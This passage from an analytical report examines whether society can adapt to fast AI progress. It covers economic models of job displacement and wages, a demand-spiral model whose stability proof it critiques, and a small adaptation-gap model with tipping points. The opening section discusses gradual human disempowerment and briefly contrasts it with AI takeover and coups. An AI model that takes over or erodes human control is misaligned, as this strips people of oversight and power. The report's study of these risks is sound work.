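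One of the paper's co-authors replied that many shareholders and chief executives already understand little of what happens inside their companies. Formal ownership does not guarantee control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the king does not decide how to spend the money. But English kings lost their powers through civil war and revolution, which people noticed at the time. The critics seem right that it is easier to explain how a few people could concentrate power in their hands than how everyone could lose it, though the two outcomes might feel much the same to most of the population.

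Another objection is that well-behaved AI would prevent the problem, because people who don't want to lose control could ask their AI systems whether it is happening and what to do about it. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigible AI, meaning AI that people can correct, would solve this kind of problem.

This works if people know what they want and have the authority to get it. One participant in the paper's discussion pointed out that people often want incompatible things. Someone may want a say in how the country is run in twenty years but also want to avoid difficult arguments today. An AI that respects the second wish is still following instructions. Obedient AI would help, but it would not settle whose instructions count. A ministry's AI would answer to the ministry and would not necessarily accept correction from a citizen.

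*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for leaving most work on this risk until later. A gradual process gives people time to study it and to use powerful AI in their response, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might be impossible to stop by the time anyone saw it coming. The essay also argues that, because human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, refusing to hand some decisions to an AI system that is better in all these respects could be a serious mistake.

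Whether waiting is wise depends on what people will still be able to do when they notice the problem. Workers can strike only while employers need them, and officials can take over from an AI system only if they know how to do its job. If these abilities fade faster than evidence builds up, even a slow process can leave people unable to respond, but nobody has measured either rate.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would be so passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces the loss of control but none that counteracts it. In his view, they treat technology as the main force in history and leave out conflict, political movements and people's ability to reflect on what is happening to them. Local campaigns against American data centres are one example of resistance.

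Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social rupture, which he calls a *social singularity*, before such AI exists. A bank can fail in a similar way, when customers who believe it will fail withdraw their money. If he is right, both a quiet slide into powerlessness and a smooth transition are less likely.

### Why smooth adoption can be dangerous

In the insurance offices described earlier, the gentlest way to automate was to leave unfilled the jobs of the 8 percent of staff who left each year. But if the offices also stop teaching anyone to settle claims by hand, only 43 percent of the experienced staff remain after ten years and 19 percent after twenty. Every annual review might show lower costs and faster payments, even as it became harder to take the work back from the AI.

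A more abrupt change would do more harm at first, but the layoffs or failures might lead to protests and new rules while experienced staff were still around. Smooth adoption produces fewer such warnings. Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University, another contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, says that people notice the personal benefits of AI immediately, and that those benefits hide wider harms such as the erosion of trust.

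Abrupt change isn't preferable, because a sudden flood of claims, cyberattacks or newly unemployed people could overwhelm the institutions that must respond, and a shock may provoke a bad response as easily as a good one. Smooth adoption gives institutions a better chance to cope, as long as they use the time to keep their alternatives open. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating decisions does not by itself permanently disempower people. They may still be able to overrule a system, replace it or change the institution that uses it. The loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to take the decisions back.

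Institutions can check whether they could still manage without AI. American aviation regulators already recommend that airline pilots fly by hand more during quiet parts of a flight. In simulations by Park and colleagues, AI failures had a similar benefit. With AI ability at 0.9, making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised human capability from 0.13 to 0.35. An insurer could have its staff settle a random sample of claims without AI every month. A ministry could occasionally reject an AI system's recommendation to find out whether its officials could carry out another plan. Such exercises cost money and seem pointless while the AI works, so the organisations under the most competitive pressure would probably be the first to drop them.

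## Economic disruption: when job loss outruns the creation of new work

When people lose their jobs, the harm depends on how soon someone offers them other work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the loss of human tasks to machines *displacement* and the creation of new tasks for humans *reinstatement*. Spreadsheets, for example, took over much of the arithmetic that bookkeepers used to do, and companies then hired analysts to build financial models that nobody would have attempted by hand.

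*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) summarises findings that, over long periods, new tasks have roughly made up for the ones that machines took over. But even when the two balance over several decades, some of those years can be very bad.

### The same job losses at two speeds

Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, automation will eliminate 300 of their jobs, and new businesses can create 20 jobs a year. If automation takes 15 years, it eliminates 20 jobs a year, and everyone who loses a job can move straight into a new one. If it takes five years, it eliminates 60 a year. By the end of the fifth year, new businesses have hired 100 of the 300 people who lost their jobs, and the other 200 are out of work. The town needs another ten years to employ them all. In both cases, all 1,000 people have jobs at the end of year 15, but the faster transition loses 1,500 person-years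 of work, an average of five years for each job automated.

This result depends on the limit of 20 new jobs a year. If every lost job instead led to a new one three years later, however many disappeared at once, the town would lose 900 years of work at either speed. Faster automation would still raise the peak number of people out of work from 60 to 180.

Economists who worry about speed therefore need to explain what limits the creation of new work, or people's ability to move into it. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models retraining as the limit, because training programmes for displaced workers have a fixed number of places. In the model, if two economies end up equally automated, the one that automated faster has more workers who could not get a place, became discouraged and left the labour force for good. If that happened to some of the 200 people in the example, the town would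 never get back to 1,000 workers.

### Why wages can rise and then collapse

A new job also helps less if it pays badly. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change as machines take over more tasks.

They break work down into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and noticing that a student looks confused. They then rank the tasks by complexity, which they would measure by how much computing power a machine needs for each one. This ranking differs from how difficult people find the tasks. Arithmetic needs almost no computing power, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot. As computing improves, machines can do tasks steadily higher in the ranking.

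This way of describing work raises a problem for reinstatement. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new job made up of old tasks: deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can do each of those tasks, they can do the new job. New jobs would then protect workers only as long as each included a task that machines still could not do.

Korinek and Suh treat tasks as complements, which means that doing more of one cannot easily make up for neglecting another. With one of the settings they use (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), one unit of labour and productivity set to 1, their equations become:

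output Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

wage = ((1 − a) × Y)²

Here a is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers. The equations hold until a reaches K/(1 + K), which is 80 percent when K is 4. After that, more automation changes neither output nor wages unless K also rises.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
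| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 |

At first, automation raises wages. Machines do the simple tasks cheaply, and workers move to the tasks that only humans can do, where labour is scarce. Later, workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks and their labour stops being scarce. As automation rises from 60 to 80 percent, output grows by a quarter while the wage falls by about 60 percent. By the end, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. The fall can be even more sudden. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then drop by 85 percent before the share reaches 91 percent.

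The table holds capital constant, but automation makes machines more profitable, so companies build more of them. This helps workers, because every extra machine makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. With 80 percent of tasks automated, raising K from 4 to 20 would raise the wage from 1.0 to 7.7. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment.

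As long as some tasks always remain for humans, the effect of automation on wages depends on its speed. The parameter values in their simulations imply two critical rates at which the share of tasks left to humans shrinks, 9 percent and 18 percent a year. Below 9 percent, faster automation means faster wage growth in the long run. Wages grow by 2 percent a year when the share shrinks by 1 percent a year, and by 10 percent when it shrinks by 5 percent. Above 9 percent, investment can no longer keep up with automation and wage growth slows, falling to 6 percent when the share shrinks by 15 percent a year. Above 18 percent, wages collapse and never recover.

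These limits are probably too high. They are based on capital eventually earning 40 percent a year after depreciation and people saving 56 percent of everything the economy produces, far more than most countries save now. If people invested less, slower automation would be enough to make wages collapse.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, and take the 5-year and 20-year dates from estimates that Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023.

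| Scenario | Progress of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to humans shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | They keep rising, at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
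| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the parameter values that Korinek and Suh list, the collapse leaves wages at about 36 percent of their starting level. In the AGI scenarios, output then grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat. Reaching AGI in 20 years instead of five only postpones this outcome. In the bout of automation, by contrast, wages recover, so a government could support people's incomes through most of the low-wage period in perhaps six years.

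Other assumptions can change the result in either direction. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of scarce raw materials, wages peak after about ten years and eventually collapse even under business as usual, because the shortage of materials holds back investment. But if AI also speeds up research, workers become more productive along with everything else. Wages could also keep growing after machines are able to do all the work if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests.

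The model leaves out much of the harm people usually mean by disruption. Its single representative household owns all the capital, so it gains more in profits than it loses in wages. In reality, many workers own little capital and would have nothing to make up for lost wages. Everyone in the model also has a job, because workers move instantly to whichever task needs them.

### Workers who take decades to move

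The rise in American imports from China in the 1990s and 2000s, which economists call the *China shock*, showed how slowly real workers move to new work. David Autor and his co-authors found that between 1992 and 2007, the average worker in an industry exposed to Chinese competition lost a total of half a year's pay relative to workers in other industries.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, model such losses by treating the economy as a set of islands, each with its own kind of job. When a machine or a foreign supplier can do an island's work more cheaply, the wage there falls to match the cheaper alternative. Workers can earn more by moving to another island, but only a certain share move each year, since finding a job or learning a new trade takes time.

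The share of workers who leave each year has to be very small to reproduce the losses in the data. Lehr and Restrepo put it at 1.8 percent for workers exposed to Chinese imports and 2.7 percent for workers in routine jobs that machines could do. At 2.7 percent, it takes about 26 years for half the workers to leave.

A wage decline therefore hurts more workers when it happens faster. Suppose machines will eventually lower the wage in an occupation by 30 percent. If this takes five years, 87 percent of the original workers will still be in the occupation and take the full cut. If it takes 25 years, half of them will have left by then.

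Lehr and Restrepo therefore recommend temporary taxes on the new technology or the imports, to hold up wages while workers are leaving.

| | Automation of routine jobs | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Share of affected workers who leave each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Welfare loss for affected workers without a tax | 1–3% | 9.5–12% |
| Best tax at first | 7.5–10% (1985–95) | 5–10% (1991–2000) |
| Result for affected workers with the tax | No loss, and a gain of up to 1% | A loss of less than 9% |

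The government would then phase out the taxes as fewer workers remained to protect. Lehr and Restrepo apply the same reasoning to Colombia, which cut its tariffs by 37.5 percent over two years from 1990. Such a rapid cut would have made sense if 20 percent of the affected workers could change jobs each year, but they estimate that 3 percent could.

Lehr and Restrepo found no overall gain from slower technological progress in either of the American cases, although the results above seem to support slowing down AI development. Suppose a worker does a job for $100 and a machine can do it for $90. A 5 percent tax raises the machine's price to $94.50, which protects the worker's wage a little, and the government can give the extra $4.50 to people who need it. If the technology advances more slowly and the machine costs $94.50 to run, the worker gets the same protection but nobody gets the $4.50.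 In their model, faster progress is always welcome as long as the government sets the best tax.

This is an argument for letting capabilities advance while slowing their adoption, but it depends on governments introducing the tax. Lehr and Restrepo find that without the tax, faster progress can make people better or worse off, depending on the circumstances. Their two cases were also relatively contained. Chinese imports directly disrupted the jobs of only 1.6 percent of the American workforce, and those workers could in principle move to other work. If AI disrupted many occupations at once, displaced workers would have fewer occupations worth moving to.

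Giving money directly to displaced workers would be better than taxing the technology, because it would not discourage anyone from using a cheaper method. But it is difficult to identify those workers. The United States has a programme for workers who lose their jobs because of trade, but according to figures that Lehr and Restrepo cite, it paid out less than one extra cent for every dollar of wages lost to Chinese competition. Proving that a marketing assistant lost her job because of AI would often be harder than checking whether a factory closed because of imports.

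### Why the young may have to do the adjusting

Lehr and Restrepo estimate how slowly workers move but say little about why. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) offer an explanation in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*. A new technology usually raises demand for certain skills. The economy adjusts quickly if these resemble the skills people already have, because experienced workers can change jobs. If they are very different, experienced workers mostly stay where they are, and the economy adjusts slowly as young people learn the new skills and enter the labour market.

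Suppose 30 percent of workers need a new skill and careers last 40 years, so 2.5 percent of the workforce retires and is replaced each year. If every new entrant learns the skill but no experienced worker does, the change takes 12 years. If experienced workers equal to another 5 percent of the workforce also retrain each year, it takes four. In Lehr and Restrepo's paper, workers leave routine jobs at close to 2.5 percent a year, about as slowly as one generation of workers replaces another.

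Adão and colleagues find that the American labour market adjusted differently to new manufacturing technology in the early twentieth century than to recent information technology. In an earlier version of the work, they found that employment in jobs that rely on cognitive skills rose strongly among younger generations but not among older ones, which suggests that such skills are hard to learn in mid-career. They warn that a forecaster who looks only at the first few years, or only at the final outcome, can badly misjudge both a technology's benefits and who receives them.

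It is unclear how useful workers' existing skills will be as AI spreads. People can give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, so an experienced solicitor or nurse may need little retraining to use one. In that case the economy might adjust faster than it did to computers. But if AI takes over solicitors' work and the new jobs are in, say, home care or electrical work, the solicitors' existing skills will help them very little.

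AI might also make it harder for young workers to advance. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out that people learn to do demanding work by doing junior work first. If companies automate the junior tasks, a new generation still enters the labour market on schedule but cannot get the experience it needs for better jobs. That would weaken the generational turnover that an economy relies on to get through a slow transition.

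### When lost wages become lost sales

In these models, people who keep their jobs generally benefit from cheaper goods. Xupeng Chen, of New York University's electrical and computer engineering department, asks whether job losses could spread to them too. Each company saves money by replacing workers with AI, but those workers were also other companies' customers. When they spend less, those companies lose sales and try to restore their profits by replacing more of their own staff.

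Chen calls the analysis "a stress test, not a forecast". A bank regulator does something similar when it checks whether a bank could survive a deep recession, without predicting that one is coming. Chen keeps track of the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers:

change in labour share = − direct displacement − β × demand shortfall + reinstatement

The coefficient β measures how strongly companies respond to disappointing sales by automating more. Chen describes three regimes:

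- **Reinstatement-dominated**: new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, and the labour share holds steady or rises.
- **Stable displacement**: the labour share falls, but it settles at a lower level.
- **Explosive displacement**: each round of job losses causes another, and the labour share heads towards zero unless the government steps in.

A loop like this can die out. In Chen's calibration, workers spend 85 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 15. If companies replace workers who earned $100 and the owners keep the money, total spending falls by $70. If companies then cut 30 cents of wages for each dollar of lost sales, they cut another $21, then about $4.40, and so on, and workers lose about $127 in total. For each round of cuts to be larger than the last, companies would have to cut more than $1.43 of wages for every dollar of lost sales. This simplified version leaves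 out the fall in owners' incomes from lost sales, which would make the loop somewhat stronger.

The result depends heavily on how much of their extra money owners spend. Chen acknowledges that they actually spend 30 to 40 cents of each extra dollar, and that the lower figure used in the example makes the test harsher. At 35 cents, spending in the example initially falls by $50 instead of $70, and companies would have to cut more than $2 of wages per dollar of lost sales to set off a spiral.

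Chen thinks AI could reduce consumer spending unusually sharply because it threatens the jobs of high earners. The top fifth of American earners account for between 47 and 65 percent of consumer spending, and many do office work that AI can do. They also have large mortgages. In Chen's model, a borrower whose income is one and a half times their debt payments has a 2 percent chance of defaulting in a given year. A permanent 20 percent cut in income raises that chance to 18 percent, and a permanent 30 percent cut raises it to 40 percent. This would become a financial crisis only if many borrowers permanently lost income at the same time and could not renegotiate their loans.

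The simulations use three growth rates for AI capability. At 5 percent a year, the labour share declines gradually. At 20 percent, consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years if the government does nothing, compared with a fall of 5 percent in the 2007–09 recession. At 40 percent, it falls by 15 to 30 percent. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different combinations of parameters. In the median run, new work absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14 percent of runs, demand fell short by more than 30 percent. That share depends on the range of parameter values Chen allowed, so it is not an estimate of the probability of a crisis.

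All three speeds assume that adoption by companies rises from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level in about 2.2 years. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this to take decades. The higher rates of capability growth come from tests of AI systems, but Cunningham and colleagues explain that rapid progress on some tasks may have little effect on the wider economy. Chen's model gives roughly the same answer as Acemoglu's when adoption is slow, feedback is weak and high earners have no special role. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only 0.7 to 1.6 percent to GDP over a decade.

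### A problem with the stability proof

Chen's claim that there is a definite boundary between stable and explosive displacement depends on a proof that does not work as printed. It considers what happens when the labour share moves slightly away from a steady level:

rate of change of the deviation = −(D − R + B) × deviation

D is the marginal strength of direct displacement, R is how strongly reinstatement responds to AI capability, and B is the strength of the demand feedback. If the expression in brackets is positive, the deviation shrinks and the economy is stable.

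A larger D makes the bracket larger, so stronger displacement should make the economy more stable, but Chen concludes that the economy is stable only if displacement is not too strong. The equation also implies that stronger demand feedback stabilises the economy, although this feedback is supposed to create the danger of a spiral, and that a stronger response from reinstatement destabilises the economy.

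Chen then gives a formula for how fast AI capability can grow before displacement becomes explosive, and says it comes from setting the bracket to zero. But setting the bracket to zero gives D + B = R, which is a different condition. The formula also conflicts with the simulations. With Chen's parameter values, it puts the boundary at 44 percent a year or higher, so even the extreme scenario, at 40 percent, should be stable, yet Chen presents it as explosive.

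The paper refers readers to an online appendix for the full derivation, and a corrected proof might restore the three regimes. The mistake does not rule out a spiral, since the $100 wage example shows how one could happen if companies reacted strongly enough. But until someone corrects the proof, there is no good reason to trust the boundary or to treat any particular speed of AI progress as the point at which a spiral begins.

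### Whether prices, investment or transfers would sustain demand

Even if the proof were sound, many economists would doubt the spiral, because the money companies save on wages does not disappear. Companies can pass it on to customers through lower prices, or spend it on new equipment, which gives other companies sales and other workers jobs. The government can tax some of it and give it to people who will spend it.

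Chen takes seriously the argument that lower prices could make up for lower wages, since people could buy as much as before if both fell by 10 percent. But companies with few competitors may keep their savings as profit instead of cutting prices, and AI may do little to reduce the cost of housing or health care. Debts also stay the same when prices fall. A household that earns $8,000 a month and pays $2,500 towards its mortgage has $5,500 left. If its income and all prices fall by 10 percent, it has $4,700 left, which buys what about $5,220 did before, or about 5 percent less than the household could buy originally.

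The objection about investment is harder to answer. Chen's equation for total demand includes investment, but Chen does not model how investment would respond to higher profits. In Korinek and Suh's model, that response keeps wages rising when automation is not too fast. A defender of the spiral could reply that companies will not build new factories if they expect fewer customers, or that they will spend the money on AI that replaces more workers. Either could happen, but Chen would need to model investment to show that either is likely.

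Chen's simulations support the objection that transfers could sustain demand. With AI capability growing by 20 percent a year, a large transfer programme that starts within six months keeps the labour share above 40 percent. A programme less than a third as large that starts after more than two years does not prevent a severe collapse. The reply to the objection is that transfers may start too late. Existing unemployment insurance starts paying almost at once, but it was designed for ordinary recessions. Chen estimates that new transfer programmes take one to three years to set up, and that retraining and similar reforms take three to ten.

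A legislature could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on payments that begin automatically when a chosen indicator crosses a threshold. GDP would be a poor indicator because, in Chen's scenarios, output can keep growing while workers' incomes fall. Unemployment claims could also rise too late, since companies may begin by leaving vacancies unfilled, and people who were never hired can't file a claim for losing a job.

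## A worked comparison: the same change in three models

The published models are hard to compare because Kim measures years without rules, Park and colleagues measure lost skill, and Chen measures the share of income that goes to workers. A much smaller model can show which few assumptions separate the main positions. The one below is an illustration made for this report, not a forecast. Its numbers are not based on data, and they are round so that readers can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

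Let x be the adaptation gap and let v be the amount of new adjustment that AI requires each year. One unit might be one large overhaul, such as rewriting the rules for medical software and retraining everyone who applies them. If v is 0.6, society faces three new overhauls every five years.

### A response that grows with the gap

In the simplest version, people respond more strongly the further behind they are:

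dx/dt = v − kx

The left side is the rate at which the gap changes, in units per year. The constant k sets how strongly society responds to a given gap. With k = 0.2, a gap of 5 leads to one completed overhaul a year.

The gap stops changing when the response equals the new need, which happens at x = v/k. It settles at 3 if v is 0.6 and at 6 if v is 1.2. After a shock, the excess over that level halves about every three and a half years. Doubling the pace of change therefore only doubles the gap. Like Kim's model, this one cannot show society being overwhelmed.

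### A response that peaks and then falls

Overwhelm requires a response that weakens when the gap gets too large:

dx/dt = v − kx / (1 + (x/h)²)

Here h is 10 and k is still 0.2. When the gap is small, the divisor is close to 1 and the equation behaves like the simpler one. At x = h, the divisor is 2 and the response reaches its peak of kh/2, or 1 unit a year. Beyond that, society completes less work each year as the gap grows. It completes 0.8 units a year when the gap is 20, the same as when the gap is 5.

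| New adjustment per year (v) | Stable gap, adaptation only | Stable gap, with overwhelm | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 3.33 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 1.2 | 6 | None: the gap grows without limit | – |

At v = 0.6, the response equals the new need when the gap is either 3.33 or 30. Between these two levels, society adapts faster than new need arrives, so the gap shrinks back towards 3.33. Above 30, society adapts more slowly than new need arrives, so the gap grows. As v rises, the two levels move closer together, and they meet at 10 when v is 1. A society at v = 0.9 still looks stable, but a sudden shock of 10 units would push the gap above the upper level, and it would then keep growing. At v = 0.6, it would take a shock of almost 27 units to do this.

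If v doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, the gap never settles. After five years it reaches 5.6, compared with 4.9 in the simpler model, so an observer could hardly tell in the first few years which equation was right. The gap passes 10 after 24 years and 30 after 81.

*Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) distinguishes systems that fail when outside pressure reaches a critical level from systems that fail when the pressure changes faster than a critical rate. The small model fails in the second way. In it, society could adapt to any total amount of AI, as long as the need for adjustment never arrived faster than 1 unit a year and never came in a large jump. According to *Adapting to a Changing Environment* (2014), scientists often find such failures puzzling because no obvious threshold separates the cases that adapt from those that don't.

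Research on accidents offers a precedent for a response that rises and then falls. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) modelled an organisation that faces a stream of interruptions, each of which its staff know how to handle. Unresolved interruptions pile up and cause stress. Stress makes people work faster at first, but eventually they make so many mistakes that they resolve fewer interruptions. In simulations, the organisation recovered after interruptions arrived at double the normal rate for a minute, but collapsed after a minute at 2.2 times the normal rate. The model grew out of an analysis of the 1977 collision at Tenerife airport, which killed 583 people after a series of small disruptions to two crews' routines.

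This is decent evidence about how people cope in a cockpit but weak evidence about how a country adapts. The psychological law that Rudolph and Repenning rely on came from experiments that gave mice electric shocks. They restrict their argument to problems that people must solve within minutes or hours, and they acknowledge that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find the same pattern. A legislature has years to respond and can hire more people. The equation may fit a hospital under cyberattack much better than a school system.

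A slower institution's response may level off instead of falling, as in the town that could create only 20 jobs a year. With a ceiling of 1 unit a year, v = 1.2 would still be too much, but at v = 0.6 society would recover from a shock of any size, given enough time.

### Twenty-eight units at once or over twenty years

Suppose that v is 0.6, the gap has settled, and AI then calls for 28 extra units of adjustment.

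| | Adaptation only | With overwhelm |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 at once | The gap jumps to 31 and is below 7 ten years later | The gap jumps to 31.3 and keeps growing |
| Evenly over 20 years | The gap peaks at 9.9, then falls back to 3 | The gap peaks at 26, then falls back to 3.33 |

The total is the same in every case, so whether the overwhelmed society recovers depends only on how smoothly the change happens. Spreading the extra units over 20 years still raises v to 2.0, twice the most the society can complete in a year, but the society recovers because the surge ends before the gap reaches 30.

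The collapse and the recovery are both slow, so for a generation both societies would look badly behind. Fifty years after the sudden shock, the gap has grown from 31.3 to about 33. After the gradual surge, it takes about 80 years to fall from 26 to 10.

The point of no return also depends on v and k staying as they are. If the society at 31.3 could halve v to 0.3 for five years, the gap would drop just below 30. Rudolph and Repenning describe an aircraft carrier with five planes waiting to land, three of them with mechanical trouble. The crew sent one to an airstrip on land. It ran out of fuel on the way, and both pilots ejected safely. The other planes landed without incident. Rudolph and Repenning think giving up one plane may have prevented something worse. A pause in AI deployment would likewise reduce the amount of work instead of speeding up the workers.

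Climate researchers have studied how far and for how long a system can exceed such a limit. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) found that for small, slow overshoots, safety depends on the size of the excess multiplied by the square of its duration. If the excess lasts twice as long, it can be only a quarter as large. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (Enache, Kozak and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the range of safe overshoots is substantially smaller than this rule implies.

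The surges considered here are too large for the rule, but the equation gives the answer directly. The gap starts at 3.33, and the table shows how long v could stay at a higher level before returning to 0.6 without the gap passing 30.

| v during the surge | Excess over the peak response | Longest safe surge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 81 years |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 41 years |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 23 years |
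| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12 years |

The excess is five times as large in the 23-year surge as in the 81-year one. Under the inverse-square rule, the safe time for the larger surge would be 36 years, so a government that relied on the rule would think it had 13 more years than it did.

Change can also be too uneven without any single large shock. Rudolph and Repenning ran two simulations with the same average number of interruptions, but one had twice the variation. The organisation with steadier interruptions coped throughout, while the other collapsed after about an hour, when a cluster of interruptions pushed it past its limit.

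### When the response makes more work, or AI makes it faster

For the third model, suppose that a quarter of the response is maladaptive and creates as much new need as it would have removed. Out of every four units of effort, three shrink the gap and one widens it, for a net gain of two, so k effectively halves to 0.1. If the response otherwise grows with the gap, the gap at v = 0.6 settles at 6 instead of 3. If overwhelm caps the response, its peak falls to 0.5, and society can no longer keep up with a pace of change it used to manage comfortably. In that case, v = 0.6 becomes unmanageable once more than a fifth of the response backfires.

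Engineers call this problem rework. Ford and Johnson, of Texas A&M's civil engineering department, have modelled how development projects fail when correcting earlier work takes the place of making progress. A hurried government rule that a court strikes down would have a similar effect, since officials would have to rewrite it and businesses would have to undo what they did to comply.

The new need appears immediately in the equation, but real maladaptation can stay hidden for years, as in the benefits office that stopped training caseworkers. The models by Battu and by Park and colleagues capture this delay better, because in them ability itself gradually declines.

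AI could also strengthen the response, for example by helping officials draft rules or teachers prepare new courses. If it doubled k to 0.4, the peak response would rise to 2 and v = 1.2 would become manageable. The stable gap would be 3.33 and the point of no return 30, the same as when v and k were both half as large, because both levels depend only on the ratio of v to k. If AI doubled the speed of both problems and solutions, society would be no further behind than before, but it would have half as much time to act after each shock.

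*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, imagines a sped-up century, which corresponds to v and k rising together. It also describes a century of normal technological change in which people fall behind because everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the small model, that would be like cutting k from 0.2 to 0.02. The peak response would be one overhaul every ten years.

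### What each position assumes

The main positions differ over v, k, and how the two respond to the gap.

| Position | New adjustment (v) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Low, and lower still when people cannot keep up | Ordinary institutions can cope, and policy can strengthen them |
| Compressed transition | Very high for a few years | k rises much less than v |
| Planned adaptation | Partly outside society's control | Preparation raises k before the need arrives |
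| Overwhelm | Any level, but jumps are especially dangerous | Weakens beyond some gap |
| Gradual disempowerment | Can be modest | k declines as AI replaces people |
| Demand spiral | The gap itself creates more job losses | Depends on new work and government transfers |

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technology can spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can adapt to it. If they are right, v should be low and should fall further as the gap grows, because an office still struggling with last year's AI system will not buy another.

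Suppose the pace of change slows as the gap x grows, with v = 1.2/(1 + x/10), so that a gap of 10 halves the pace. Even with overwhelm, the gap now settles at 5, where the new need and the response are both 0.8 units a year. There is no point of no return, because the response exceeds the new need at any larger gap. Without this brake, the same starting pace of 1.2 led to a gap that grew without limit.

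But the brake works only if the people falling behind control the pace. A hospital can delay buying an AI system, but it can't control when an attacker uses one against it. An insurer may automate before it is ready because its competitors have. The slow-diffusion view is therefore most convincing for changes that organisations choose for themselves, and least convincing for misuse and competitive pressure.

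In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan sums up his advice for policymakers as improving resilience and promoting diffusion. More resilience would raise k, and faster diffusion would raise v. Doing both leaves society less far behind only if k rises proportionally more than v, which is possible if the institutions that have to respond also adopt AI.

Advocates of planned adaptation want to raise k early, and the equation with overwhelm gives a reason to do so, because reform takes up the time of people who would otherwise be working on the gap. At v = 0.9, a reorganisation that occupied a fifth of them would temporarily lower the peak response from 1 to 0.8, and the gap would grow until the reorganisation ended. Rudolph and Repenning similarly warn that stopping to rethink in the middle of a crisis can make it worse. They recommend rules that people set beforehand and then follow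 without question, such as the time by which Everest climbers must turn back even if they have not reached the summit. An automatic payment to the unemployed is a rule of this kind.

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI creates new problems no faster than before. At v = 0.6, society can keep up as long as k is above 0.12. If k started at 0.2 and fell by 2 percent a year as people handed over more of their work, it would drop below 0.12 after about 25 years.

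### What the model leaves out

The model has one gap for the whole of society. Suppose instead that two equal groups each have their own gap, and that one faces v = 1.2 while the other faces no change. The average is a manageable 0.6, but the first group falls further and further behind. The first group might be younger workers or the people of one region, and the second might see no reason to help.

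The equations also leave out politics. People argue over which adjustments are necessary and who should pay for them, and some benefit from the gap, such as an AI company that may prefer weak rules. Public anger could lower v by delaying data centres, or lower k by bringing down a government that was about to act. In the equations, society responds only after a gap appears, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions can anticipate a danger and restrict a deployment before the harm spreads.

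In the model, a gap that stops growing counts as success, whatever happens in the meantime. But if one of the three missing overhauls is screening orders for synthetic DNA, a stable gap of 3 could still allow an engineered pandemic, and closing the gap later would not reverse the deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki also say that their framework, which compares capability with control, does not provide a calibrated measure of how well institutions work. A forecaster would need such a measure to put real numbers into the equations here.

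Institutions also affect one another. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of climate systems, such as an Atlantic current and the Amazon rainforest. When one system tips, it can push the other past its own threshold. Whether the other recovers depends on how strongly the two are linked and how quickly each one changes. Similarly, a wave of layoffs could push a benefits agency that had been coping well past its threshold.

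### The facts that would separate the positions

For all these omissions, the model turns a broad argument about whether society will adapt into narrower questions of fact:

- How fast do new capabilities arrive, and do they come steadily or in jumps? The same 28 units were either manageable or not, depending on the answer.
- Does adoption slow down when organisations cannot cope? If it does, the slow-diffusion view holds even at a high starting pace. If competition or AI itself removes the brake, the view loses its strongest argument.
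- When a backlog grows, do institutions complete more work, the same amount or less? Rudolph and Repenning suggest a warning sign: output first rises with the backlog, then falls while the backlog keeps growing.
- Does AI help the people who respond as much as it adds to their work? Faster drafting would not help a regulator much if the number of cases grew faster still.
- How much of the response has to be done again? With the numbers used here, the difference between a tenth and a quarter decides whether society keeps up.

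## How fast and how evenly capabilities arrive

In the small model, society could absorb 28 extra units of adjustment over twenty years but not all at once. Whether AI capabilities arrive gradually or in jumps depends partly on how they are measured. AI models have improved very quickly on software tasks that a computer can mark. Their progress across ordinary office work looks slower and more even, and inside AI companies they still fail at many tasks that would take a person an hour.

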